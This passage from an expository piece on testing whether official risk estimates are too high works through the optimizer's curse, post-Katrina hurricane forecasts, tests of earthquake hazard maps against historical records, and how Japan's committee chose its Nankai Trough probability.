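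Fotouhi argued that the central program had stacked cautious assumptions. His main example was ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize medical equipment. According to an EPA proposal he cited, the choice of dose-response model and the use of an upper confidence limit together produced an overstatement of up to fivefold. He also repeated a criticism that the program's value was at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the body. That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the natural level may itself cause some cancers, and the program was estimating the effect of adding to it.

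Before joining EPA, Fotouhi was a lawyer whose clients included Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide, according to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026). EPA replied that he had complied with its ethics rules. California's regulators, who want stricter limits than the federal government, proposed their own cancer value in May 2026. *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise* (Borst, 2026) reported that their director called it "very similar" to the one Fotouhi disputed. Because both sides have interests, a reviewer would do better to examine the two choices than to rely on either agency's conclusion.

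The reorganization could make it harder to compare risks. Fotouhi wants each office to make scientific judgments that suit the laws it administers. That is reasonable for deciding how cautious to be, but a chemical's potency does not depend on which office regulates it. EPA created the central program in 1985 partly to make its assessments consistent. If the air and water offices now use different dose-response models, officials will no longer know whether one risk estimate is higher because the risk is greater or because the models differ.

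EPA is also publishing less for reviewers to check. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the agency's latest air pollution data lacked the cancer risk estimates that communities had used for decades. Anyone checking whether those risks are overstated must now calculate them first.

### Picking the largest of several estimates

An estimate can be too high even if the assessor made no cautious choices. Officials often estimate many hazards and spend money on whichever looks largest. A hazard can top the list because it is large, because its estimate happens to be too high, or both, so the top estimate tends to be too high even if the estimates as a group are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this selection effect in people who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed.

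In their simplest case, three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This error shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If the true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper, which gave 0.22. If they are 3 apart, it is too high by 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

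Hazards can differ by factors of ten or more, so it is easier to measure them in powers of ten. Suppose an agency estimates ten hazards whose true sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in these units, a factor of about three, and its errors have the same standard deviation. The estimates then vary more than the true sizes, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the top estimate will be about 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 powers of ten above the group average, or 12 times as large.

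Because real differences and errors contribute equally to the variation, half of that 1.09 is error on average. The hazard at the top of the list is therefore about 0.54 powers of ten above the group average, or 3.5 times as large, and the agency has overstated it by a factor of about 3.5. With 30 hazards instead of ten, the factor would be about 5.3.

To correct for this, the agency can move each estimate toward the group average. If *s* is the standard deviation of the true sizes and *e* that of the errors, it should keep a fraction

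*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

of the distance between the estimate and the average, measured in powers of ten. Here the fraction is one half, which reduces the top estimate from 12 times the average to 3.5. That is a median. The expected value is about 40% higher, because there is still some chance that the hazard is much larger.

If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. *The optimizer's curse (2026)*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that in this case the estimate is inflated but the choice is not a bad one. The agency would still be right to put this hazard first, but might spend too much on it. When some estimates are more uncertain than others, the ranking can also change. Suppose one hazard looks 20 times as large as the average, with an error standard deviation of 1 power of ten, and another looks 10 times as large,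 with an error standard deviation of 0.25. With *s* still 0.5, the correction reduces the first to 1.8 times the average and the second to 6.3 times.

This method's weakness is that someone has to guess *s*. If the agency wrongly assumed that true sizes had a standard deviation of 1, it would keep 80% of each estimate's distance from the average, and the top estimate would still be about twice what it should be. If it assumed 0.25, it would keep only 20%, and the top estimate would be about half what it should be. The agency could instead estimate *s*² by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates. But with ten hazards the result would be 0.25 give or take about 0.24, which hardly narrows the guess. The agency must also decide which hazards belong in the group, since it makes little sense to move an estimate for a pandemic toward the average for food additives.

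### Risks that are hard to analyze

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that people who study existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. He suggests that someone who first hears of such a danger might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and that there would be about a 90% chance that understanding it much better would make them less worried. Climate researchers have tested models and evidence from past changes in temperature, but when Garfinkel wrote, people studying AI that pursues the wrong goals had mostly analogies, abstract arguments and experiments on systems such as game-playing programs. Concern about AI might therefore remain high mostly because nobody could settle the question. Rules that require precautions whenever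 experts cannot rule out a danger, such as some AI companies' safety thresholds, likewise give more weight to dangers that are hard to study.

Garfinkel argues that the concern can still be rational. Suppose that out of every ten dangers initially given a 10% chance of being real, researchers would dismiss nine and confirm one after thorough study. A danger that nobody can study stays at 10%, so it ranks higher than the ones researchers have dismissed. It ranks there because of ignorance, but 10% is still the correct probability, since one in ten such dangers is real and the rest are negligible. Someone could expect to become less worried after learning more and still be right to give the danger priority now. Judged by the evidence at the time, that person has not overstated the risk.

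This defense depends on the 10% starting figure. If only one in 100 such dangers had proved real, the same reasoning would leave the unstudied danger at 1%. Garfinkel observes that some people who worry about AI seem to start near 50%, while others, himself included, start low and expect arguments to raise their estimate. When there is little evidence, the starting figure largely determines the final one, so a reviewer should ask each assessor what figure they started from and why.

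A low estimate can also be too low because the hazard is hard to analyze. Garfinkel quotes an argument that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, most of the risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the probability at 1 in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If the probability is 1 in 100 when the analysis is flawed, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the original estimate.

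## Testing the estimate against the record

Checking an estimate factor by factor can miss a mistake that the assessor and the reviewer share. Comparing the estimate with the record of past events provides a separate test. If the estimate implies that something should have happened several times by now and it hasn't, the estimate, the record or the comparison is wrong.

### How long a silence has to last

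If an event has a return period of *T* years and strikes at random, the chance of none in *t* years is

exp(−*t*/*T*).

Suppose a reviewer treats a record with no events as surprising if its probability would be 5% or less were the estimate correct. The record must then cover about three return periods, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. It therefore takes about 300 years without a flood to cast doubt on an estimate of one flood in 100 years, and about 7,400 years for an estimate of one in 2,475. A record of *t* years without an event casts doubt only on estimates of more than one event every *t*/3 years. For example, a 60-year gauge record with no flood is strong evidence against an estimate of one flood every ten years, but not against one every 50.

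Even a test that ran for 300 years would miss many errors. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an error of a given size. If the "100-year" flood really comes once in 200 years, the chance of 300 years without one, which would expose the error, is only 22%. If it comes once in 1,000 years, the chance is 74%, so the test would still miss a tenfold overstatement about one time in four. An estimate may therefore pass only because the test had too little power.

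The formula can also be used to detect understatement. If an assessor gives an event a 1,000-year return period and it happens within ten years, either the estimate was wrong or an event with about a 1 in 100 chance occurred. But a reviewer should ask why that estimate came up for review. Among 100 correct estimates like this for unrelated hazards, about one event will happen within ten years, and people will investigate that estimate because the event happened.

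In 2025, for the first time in ten years, no hurricane made landfall in the United States. Farney and Terwey (2026), who work for the modeling firm Verisk, warned insurers not to infer much from it. The long-term average is 1.7 landfalls a year, so about 18% of years should have none even if the hazard never changes. The Atlantic as a whole had a near-average season, with five hurricanes.

### Hurricane forecasts after Katrina

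Risk Management Solutions (RMS), AIR Worldwide and EQECAT sold insurers computer models that simulated thousands of storms and estimated the damage. The firms had based the frequency of hurricanes in these models on more than a century of records. The 2004 and 2005 seasons, which included Hurricane Katrina, cost insurers over $80 billion. In 2006 all three firms issued models for the next five years, predicting average losses 35 to 40% above the long-term average.

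RMS had a scientific reason to expect more damage. It pointed to warmer water in the tropical Atlantic (Insurance Journal, 2006), and Gray (2021), in the history *Hazardous simulations*, considers it scientifically credible to worry that past weather was no longer a reliable guide. The size of the increase had weaker support. In October 2005 RMS brought four scientists to a hotel room in Bermuda and asked how many hurricanes would form and reach land from 2006 to 2010. They gave four different answers, all above the historical average, and RMS averaged them. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reported that this raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the country from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

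All four scientists already believed that hurricane activity was rising. One of them, Jim Elsner, told St. John, "We were just winging it." His research suggested that storms would shift north toward the Carolinas, but RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. Two of the four later stopped supporting the estimates, while a third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again. Florida's official reviewers planned to reject the model, partly because of how few experts RMS had chosen, and the company withdrew it.

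By then the forecast had affected the market. A.M. Best, which rates insurers' finances, tested whether each insurer could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row, as the five-year model calculated them. St. John reported that the industry would have needed another $82 billion in capital to pass. This was money to hold in reserve, not an expected loss. Insurers tried to close the gap by raising premiums and canceling policies. State Farm's Florida customers faced a 47% premium increase.

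Karen Clark, who founded AIR and later left to start an advisory firm, compared the forecasts with what happened. She published the results for the first three years with the Society of Actuaries (2009), and the trade site PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported her five-year totals.

| | Long-term average | Forecasts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes, 2006–2008 | 17.7 | 22.0 to 25.2 | 19 |
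| US hurricane landfalls, 2006–2008 | 5.1 | 6.4 to 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses, 2006–2008 | $30 billion | $37.2 to $42 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Insured losses, 2006–2010 | $50 billion | $60.4 to $68.2 billion | $15.2 billion |

Clark derived the forecast figures herself by applying each firm's percentage increase in losses to the long-term averages. The storm counts are rough because the firms expected some of the extra losses to come from stronger storms.

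The forecasts were at least four times the actual losses over five years, but the long-term average was also more than three times too high. Losses depend so much on a few large storms that five years of data are barely enough to judge between the two. Katrina alone cost insurers about $40 billion. According to PropertyCasualty360, Clark's firm noted in 2008 that one more Katrina, or two more years like 2004, would bring losses up to the highest forecast.

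The firms replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). AIR said that its warm-ocean model was never a forecast for particular seasons. RMS said that its figures were probabilities, correct "on average, over many five-year periods," and St. John quoted the company's view that one lull did not disprove them. EQECAT argued that the result depended on the starting year. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, more than any of the models predicted.

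EQECAT was right that hurricane losses are volatile. But the firms had raised their forecasts because of the 2004 and 2005 seasons, so those seasons cannot also be used to test the forecasts. The test should start in 2006, the first year the forecasts covered.

Testing RMS's own landfall rate shows that its reply is partly right. No major hurricane struck the United States from 2006 to 2010. The chance of that was exp(−4.5), or 1.1%, at RMS's rate of 0.90 a year, and 4.3% at the long-term rate of 0.63, so a reviewer using the 5% rule would have rejected both rates. The five quiet years could not refute RMS's rate in favor of the old one, but they were about four times as likely under the old rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely in 2005 should have given the old one a probability of about 80% by the end of 2010.

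If a five-year forecast can be judged only over many five-year periods, the natural test is a hindcast, which applies the method to past years. Caron, Hermanson and colleagues tested several methods this way for periods between 1961 and 2014 in *How Skillful Are the Multiannual Forecasts of Atlantic Hurricane Activity?* Two of the six researchers worked at RMS. Each method correctly placed the coming five years in the top, middle or bottom third of hurricane activity 60 to 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The methods did worst when activity was about to change, which is when an insurer most needs a forecast. The purely statistical method, the kind modeling firms had used, understated its uncertainty and did not do significantly better than assuming average activity.

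That shows some skill, but the 50 forecasts overlap and cover only ten separate five-year periods. Caron and colleagues also counted hurricanes in the Atlantic, but insurers pay for the ones that reach land. The 2010 season was one of the busiest on record, yet no hurricane struck the United States. Some increase was defensible in 2005, but the evidence did not support a figure as definite as 40%.

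The lull in major landfalls continued through 2016. At an average of 0.63 major landfalls a year, the chance of 11 straight seasons without one is about 1 in 1,000 if the start date is chosen in advance, but the chance of at least one gap that long somewhere in the record since 1900 is about 7%. In February 2017, a few months before Harvey and Irma struck, RMS (2017) announced that its five-year forecast had fallen below the long-term rate for the first time, by 6% for major hurricanes.

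RMS then raised its forecast for major hurricanes only slightly. Imbers Quintana (2019) explained in *How Did the 2017-2018 Hurricanes Affect Medium-Term Rates?* that two seasons reveal little about a trend that lasts for decades. The 2004 and 2005 seasons also revealed little about such a trend.

### Pooling many places

Earthquake hazard estimates are harder to test because the shaking that matters for buildings is rare at any one site. If shaking occurs at random, the typical relative error in its estimated rate is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of occurrences observed. Getting within 20% therefore takes 25 occurrences. Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?* that this would take about 12,000 years at one site for shaking with a 475-year return period.

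An observer can shorten the wait by watching many sites at once. If 100 sites are independent, three years at all of them provide as much evidence as 300 years at one. Ward (1995), in *Area-Based Tests of Long-Term Seismic Hazard Predictions*, proposed such a test for whole maps. If a map gives each site in an area a 30% chance of some level of shaking within a certain period, about 30% of the area should experience it in that time.

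Nearby sites are not independent, because one large earthquake can shake them all. A hundred stations in one city may provide little more evidence than one. Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps...*, therefore narrowed 690 California stations to about 150 that were at least 25 kilometers apart, a distance they admit was arbitrary. The maps' predictions of peak acceleration, the strongest jolt at each site, agreed well with about 15 years of records. Predictions of slower shaking, which matters more for tall buildings, were mostly too high.

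Mak and Schorlemmer also calculated the power of their test. For shaking with a 100-year return period, it had at least a 90% chance of detecting an error only if the true rate was less than 0.4 times or more than twice the forecast. For a 400-year return period, the true rate had to be about three times the forecast. Another 15 years of records would reduce that to 2.2 times, but the test would still usually miss an error of 50%.

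Italy has longer instrument records. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023) pooled records from 143 stations, some of which had run for nearly 50 years. Because one earthquake can shake many stations, the study simulated 500,000 earthquake histories for each test to see how much the number of exceedances would vary, rather than discarding neighboring stations. For shaking with a 50-year return period, the model behind Italy's building code predicted that its peak acceleration values would be exceeded between 76 and 140 times across the stations. The stations recorded 46 exceedances. Across three models and three measures of shaking, eight of the nine tests at this return period failed, all because strong shaking was rarer than predicted.

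For a 2,475-year return period, all nine tests passed. But in each test, the range expected from a correct model started at zero, so even a record with no exceedances would have passed. The tests therefore could not have detected an overestimate of this shaking, even a tenfold one.

One region's history can also make a hazard map look too low when it isn't. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) simulated earthquake histories using the same assumptions as a hazard map. The average over many histories matched the map, but single histories varied widely, and rare large earthquakes caused shaking much stronger than the mapped values. A single earthquake with shaking above the mapped values is therefore poor evidence that the map is too low.

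### Earthquake maps that seemed too high

Written accounts can extend the test back for centuries. *California Historical Intensity Mapping Project (CHIMP)* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2020) compiles 46,502 observations of shaking from 62 earthquakes between 1857 and 2019, drawn from sources including newspapers, government questionnaires and interviews. Researchers assigned each account an intensity, a number that describes how the shaking affected buildings and the objects inside them. The accounts showed less strong shaking than the USGS hazard model predicted.

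Maps from four other countries gave the same result. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compared the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level with the expected share, which is 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*) for a record of length *t* and a map with return period *T*.

| Place | Years of records | Map's return period | Sites expected to exceed it | Sites that did |
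|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | 475 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 | 33% | 3% |

If the maps were right, about half of these results should have been above the prediction, and the chance of all five falling below it would be about 1 in 32. Sensational reporting could not explain the gap either, because newspapers that concentrated on the worst damage would have made past shaking look stronger than it was.

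The researchers then tested other explanations on the California data. Allowing for local soil and rock made the gap slightly wider. The maps included earthquakes down to magnitude 5, but the historical collection was complete only above magnitude 6 or 6.6. Gallahue, Salditch and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring the Effect of Minimum Magnitude on California Seismic Hazard Models* that removing the smaller earthquakes from the maps closed 10 to 35% of the gap, depending on the cutoff.

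The maps also showed the mean of many alternative models, and a few models with high estimates pulled the mean above the median. Using the median instead closed about 10% of the gap in California and 14% in France. A decision should still rest on the mean, because it is the expected value.

The largest cause of the gap was the way the map and the record were compared. Hazard maps give acceleration or velocity, which instruments measure, while historical accounts give intensity. To compare them, researchers convert the map's values into intensities with an equation fitted to earthquakes that have both kinds of data. These equations work well for typical shaking in an earthquake but can be very inaccurate when the shaking is far from typical. The values in building-code maps come mostly from unusually strong shaking, for which the equations give intensities that are too high, so the map seems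 to predict more damage than it does. Correcting the equation in California closed 40 to 70% of the gap.

On California's 475-year map, a correction of that size would raise the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level from 6% to between 15 and 22%, still short of the expected 29%. The 2024 paper concluded that neither the maps nor the historical accounts were systematically biased. Seth Stein, one of the researchers, had suspected serious problems with the maps when the work began ten years earlier, according to Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*

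Instrument records offer a partial check because they need no conversion to intensity. Mak and Schorlemmer's California results support the new explanation, since recorded peak accelerations agreed with the maps. The Italian results support it less, because stations there also recorded accelerations directly, yet shaking with a 50-year return period was still rarer than all three models predicted. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that missing records or how the models treat clusters of earthquakes might be responsible. Researchers built the conversion equations for the other four countries in the same way and expect a similar bias, but nobody has corrected those equations yet.

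A reviewer who had stopped in 2020 could have told California that its map predicted strong shaking at more than four times as many sites as had experienced it, and recommended weaker building codes. Most of the evidence for that advice would have come from a fault in the check. When an estimate fails a test, a reviewer should check that both sides of the comparison measure the same thing and count the same events before recommending a lower estimate.

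### Evidence older than written records

Some landscapes preserve evidence about past earthquakes that goes back further than any written record. In dry country, a boulder may stand on a base so narrow that strong shaking would topple it. If a geologist can work out how long the boulder has stood there and how hard the ground must shake to knock it over, its survival puts an upper limit on the shaking at that spot over thousands of years.

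We can test a hazard map against a fragile rock that is still standing. Suppose the map gives a return period of 2,475 years for shaking strong enough to topple the rock, and the rock has stood for 10,000 years. If the map were right, the rock's chance of surviving that long would be exp(−4.04), or about 2%. An instrument network would need many centuries to produce evidence as strong about a single site. But a rock shows only whether shaking ever passed its toppling point, so Beauval and colleagues treat such rocks as evidence of an upper limit on past shaking, not of how often weaker shaking occurs.

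Geologists also find only the rocks that are still standing. If they searched 50 separate regions where the map was correct, they would expect to find one where such a rock had survived by luck. A reviewer should ask how many places they searched and what they found in the others. The chance of survival also depends on how long the rock has been in its present position. If it has been there for only 3,000 years, that chance rises from 2% to 30%.

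Floods also leave a record, because a very high river can deposit sand and silt in caves or sheltered hollows far above its usual level. A geologist who dates the layers can count the floods that reached that height. Four layers in 2,000 years suggest one such flood every 500 years, with a typical error of about 50% by the same 1/√*N* rule. Later floods may have washed some layers away, which would make the hazard look too low. Dams, farming or a different climate may also have changed the river, so even a long, accurate record can be a poor guide to the next 50 years.

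### Whether revisions keep going the same way

A reviewer can also examine how an estimate has changed over time, which is useful for events that have never happened. A probability should equal the average of the probabilities the assessor expects to hold later. An assessor who expects next year's data to lower a 10% estimate to 5% on average should lower it to 5% now. New evidence will still move a well-made estimate, but nobody should be able to predict whether it will rise or fall on average.

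An unbiased estimate can still be revised in the same direction most of the time. Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and an assessor estimates the chance of a flood by a date ten years away. The estimate starts at 9.6% and falls by about one percentage point after every quiet year. About nine times in ten, no flood comes and the estimate falls steadily to zero. Otherwise, a flood comes and the estimate jumps to 100%, which balances the falls on average. A steady decline in one estimate of a rare disaster is therefore weak evidence that the assessor started too high.

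Some estimates should change in a predictable direction. An upper bound should usually fall as better data reduce the uncertainty. An estimate for "the next 30 years" covers a new period every year, so it can rise steadily if the danger builds up over time, as Japan's official model assumes for the Nankai Trough earthquake.

The size of the changes in an estimate can also reveal overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) developed a test that adds up the squared changes in a probability *p*. For a well-made estimate, the total should on average equal the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose an estimate goes from 20% to 40%, back to 20%, up to 40% and back again. The squared changes add up to 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, but the uncertainty has not fallen. The estimate's author probably overreacted to each piece of news. One such case could be chance, so the test works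 best on a large collection of estimates.

The first test can use only a few revisions of RMS's hurricane rates. The company cut its estimate of major landfalls from 0.90 a year to 0.80 in 2008, and by 2017 the estimate was below the long-term average. Quiet seasons should have lowered any reasonable estimate, so the cuts alone prove little. The method behind the 2008 figure is more informative. RMS asked seven experts to rank 39 climate models, and one of them, Roger Pielke, thought the whole set "biased upwards." Pielke later ranked the models at random and got nearly the same result as the experts, according to St. John. If so, the choice of models had largely determined the figure before the experts met.

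The test is more powerful when a reviewer can compare many of an agency's first estimates with its later ones. EPA's early figures for benzene from maleic anhydride plants were about five times its final ones. If an agency's first estimates fall on average when revised, it should lower its new ones accordingly. The reviewer must include estimates that looked small at first, because if an agency re-examines only its most alarming figures, the selection effect alone will make them fall.

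## Finding out how an official figure was chosen: the Nankai Trough earthquake

When a reviewer cannot tell from past events whether an official figure is too high, they can look at how officials chose it. Japan's figure for the next great earthquake in the Nankai Trough is a good example because a journalist obtained the minutes of the meetings where officials decided what the public would see. The trough runs for about 700 kilometers off Japan's Pacific coast, where one plate of the earth's crust slides beneath another. At least nine great earthquakes have struck there since 684, the latest in 1944 and 1946.

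### Tokai and Kobe

In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned of a great earthquake in the Tokai region, at the eastern end of the Nankai Trough. Two years later Japan passed a law that assumed scientists could predict this earthquake shortly before it struck. Nobuo Fukuwa, an earthquake engineer who has advised the government, describes those years in the Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026). He remembers footage of drills in which seismologists rode to the Meteorological Agency in police cars. The government gave up the assumption about 40 years after passing the law.

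The 1995 earthquake struck Kobe instead. Takeshi Sagiya, an earthquake scientist at Nagoya University, writes that local people had not recognized the danger at all and had taken almost no measures against strong shaking. Manabu Hashimoto, formerly of Kyoto University, told The Japan Times in 2024 that the government had prepared only for a Tokai earthquake, which led people around Kobe to think one unlikely there. Neither cites a survey of what residents believed. Fukuwa adds that the damage was most conspicuous in old wooden houses, which building engineers rarely dealt with, so the focus on Tokai was not the only reason Kobe fared badly.

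After the Kobe earthquake, the government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. Its Earthquake Research Committee publishes the chance of a large earthquake within 30 years on faults all over the country, which ought to have spread attention more evenly.

### From a harbor to a probability

For the Nankai Trough, the committee used the time-predictable model. The model assumes that strain builds up between the plates at a steady rate and that an earthquake occurs when it reaches a fixed limit. A bigger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one comes later. Dividing the strain released by the last earthquake by the rate at which strain builds up gives an estimate of the time between the two.

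The Earthquake Research Committee judged the strain released by each earthquake from how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. It rose 1.8 meters in 1707, 1.2 meters in 1854 and 1.15 meters in 1946. The committee's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版）* (2013) divides the 1854 uplift by the 92 years that followed it to get a rate of about 13 millimeters a year. At that rate, the strain behind the 1.15 meters of 1946 would take 88.2 years to build up again. The only check the data allow is the interval after the 1707 earthquake, which the same method puts at 138 years and which was actually 147.

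Intervals between earthquakes vary, so the committee assumed a distribution with an average of 88.2 years and a standard deviation of 20 to 24% of that average. It counted the earthquakes of 1944 and 1946 as one event, 67 years before January 2013. The chance of an earthquake in the following 30 years is the share of intervals ending between 67 and 97 years, divided by the share lasting more than 67 years.

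For other faults and trenches, the committee normally used the average interval between past earthquakes and ignored uplift. Historians have probably missed no Nankai earthquakes since 1361, and the ones since then came 117 years apart on average. The table uses the same distribution for both averages, with a standard deviation of 20%.

| | Time-predictable model | Average of past intervals |
|---|---|---|
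| Average interval | 88.2 years | 116.9 years |
| Intervals shorter than 67 years | 10% | 0.3% |
| Intervals shorter than 97 years | 72% | 20% |
| Chance of an earthquake within 30 years of January 2013 | 69% | 20% |

With a standard deviation of 24%, the first method gives a probability of 64%, and the committee published "60 to 70%". Changing the average interval by 29 years cuts the probability by more than two-thirds.

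The standard method also has weaknesses. Its estimate ranged from 6 to 30%, depending on which past earthquakes the committee counted. The estimate depends heavily on whether the count includes the 1605 earthquake, which caused a large tsunami but little shaking and may have come from a different part of the plate boundary. Leaving it out lowers the 20% to 10% or less. The committee also calculated what the method would have given just before the earthquakes of the 1940s, and got about 10 to 60%. It therefore pointed out that 20% was no reason to relax.

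### What the committee members said

Keiichi Ozawa, a reporter at the newspaper Chunichi Shimbun, started work on the story in February 2018, when the committee raised the figure from about 70% to between 70 and 80%. His series ran in English in The Japan Times (2020). The figure rose without any new discovery, because under the time-predictable model the probability went up by about one percentage point with every year that passed without an earthquake.

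Hashimoto sat on the subcommittee of scientists who prepared the 2013 assessment. He writes in *Validity of Application of Time Predictable Model to the Nankai Trough Earthquake* that the subcommittee opposed the time-predictable model and concluded that Nankai should be treated the same as everywhere else. The decision then went to joint meetings with disaster-prevention specialists, and Ozawa obtained the minutes.

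In December 2012 an education ministry official offered the joint meeting four options. It could publish no probability, publish only the 20% as the most scientifically accurate figure available, publish both figures, or publish both and mark one as more official. The disaster specialists rejected all four.

Officials came back in February 2013 with four more options. The summary could give both figures equal weight, give the high one with the low one for reference, leave out the low one, or give the high one only for reference and leave out the low one. They warned that seismologists most wanted to avoid the third option, which posed "a huge problem from a scientific viewpoint".

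The members at first leaned toward printing both figures. One said that governments could be asked to plan for the higher figure. Another said that reporters would ask questions and that the committee could not hide the lower one. Then, The Japan Times reports, a member argued forcefully for leaving out the lower figure because the first task was to secure a budget, and opinion shifted. Others worried about headlines announcing that the probability had dropped, or wanted time to brief reporters first. The person who seems to have been chairing the meeting closed it by recording the third option as the most suitable. The minutes do not name the speakers, so outsiders cannot tell whether those who spoke of budgets stood to receive any of the money.

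The summary of the 2013 report accordingly gave a probability of 60 to 70% and rated the estimate's reliability as "unknown". It noted that the explanatory section contained probabilities calculated without the model, but it left out the figures themselves, which were on page 43. The same summary stated that more than one interpretation would be set out where the data allowed it.

### The planners' reasons

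The committee was revising its assessment in a hurry because it had failed to anticipate the size of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. The government's new worst case for Nankai was 323,000 deaths. Someone responsible for evacuation routes on that coast could reasonably fear that mayors would take "20%" as a reason to wait. One member of the joint committee also argued that people would be confused if later research changed the figure again, and asked for more research before lowering it.

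Hashimoto accepts part of this, since one interval had lasted only about 90 years and scientists did not understand the trough well enough to rule out another short one. He objects that the report did not explain how the joint committee reached its decision, not that the committee let the planners' concerns prevail. He asked the committee to add an explanation, but it refused, which left readers to assume that the figure came from science alone.

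Fukuwa quotes Toshikata Sano, a pioneer of earthquake-resistant building, who wrote in 1926 that builders could not wait a hundred years for the river to run clear. That is a good argument for building before the science is finished, but it applies equally if the probability is 20%, because a one-in-five chance of a disaster on this scale would justify a great deal of spending. The member who suggested printing both figures and planning for the higher one had found a cautious approach that hid nothing, and the committee did much the same 12 years later.

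### The trouble with the harbor measurements

Hashimoto's main technical objection is that the committee treated the three uplifts as exact. The 1707 figure rests on a measurement from 1759. Kunihiko Shimazaki and Takashi Nakata, who proposed the model in 1980, corrected that measurement for the sinking of the land since 1707. Nobody recorded how people took the early measurements, or the state of the tide and waves. When Hashimoto added random errors of 30 centimeters to the two older uplifts and 10 centimeters to the latest, the waiting time ranged from about 80 to 110 years. Under similar assumptions, *Is it valid to apply time predictable model* puts the next earthquake between the 2020s and the 2050s.

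The calculation above gives a 30-year probability of 82% for a waiting time of 80 years and 29% for 110 years. Measurement error alone could therefore have made the official figure too low. But most of the range lies above 88.2 years, so allowing for error should have lowered the estimate somewhat.

He also compared the harbor with land surveys. If the uplift in an earthquake is strain being released, the land should sink at the same average rate while strain builds up again. That would be 13 millimeters a year, but surveys near Murotsu measured 5 to 7. The difference would have to be permanent uplift, about 0.7 meters in 1707 and 0.6 in 1854. But old shells along the coast show no sign that the land has risen by a meter or more in the last thousand years.

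*Is the Long-Term Probability of the Occurrence of Large Earthquakes* (2022) also raises two objections to the committee's logic. The committee had just decided that Nankai earthquakes vary greatly in where and how the fault breaks, yet it used one port to represent the whole trough. The distribution it used also assumes that every earthquake releases the same strain, whereas in the time-predictable model the amount varies. The paper recommends that the committee use the same method for Nankai as for other faults.

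The committee knew of most of these problems in 2013 and listed several in its explanatory section. It cited studies for and against the model, and kept the model because nothing had decisively refuted it. That was a weak reason, since nothing had decisively refuted the standard method either.

Hashimoto later went to the archives with Ozawa and the earthquake historian Yasuyuki Kano. Their 2023 paper, *Reexamination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port based on the Kubono Documents*, reports that the family papers behind the 1707 figure were copies of other officials' records. Thousands of laborers had also worked on the harbor every year since 1679, which could have changed the water depth. Ozawa had by then both exposed the decision as a reporter and co-written the research against it, so a reviewer should want a second opinion. Shimazaki and Nakata have since done their own study of the family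 papers and stand by their figure.

### Two ranges since 2025

Hashimoto, Ozawa and Kano's *Examination of Uplift at the Murotsu Port Based on Documents*, a fuller version of this research, prompted the Earthquake Research Committee to reconsider its estimate. The committee's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）* (2025), published in September, gives a 30-year probability of 60 to 90% or more from a revised model that still uses the harbor data, and 20 to 50% from the intervals between past earthquakes alone. The committee considers neither method scientifically better. According to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the committee put the lower range in the main text because of experts' views and questions in parliament.

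The revised model treats the uplifts as uncertain. The 1707 uplift is now 1.83 meters (standard deviation 0.51), and the 1854 uplift is 1.13 meters (standard deviation 0.52). The average wait rose from 88.2 to 95.9 years. Each probability range is a 70% credible interval, so even if its model is right, there is a 30% chance that the probability lies outside it.

The low range is higher than the 20% of 2013 partly because 12 more years had passed. Repeating the table's simple calculation for January 2025 gives 38%. The committee had updated its high figure every year but not its low one, so by 2025 critics who still quoted 20% were understating the standard method's result.

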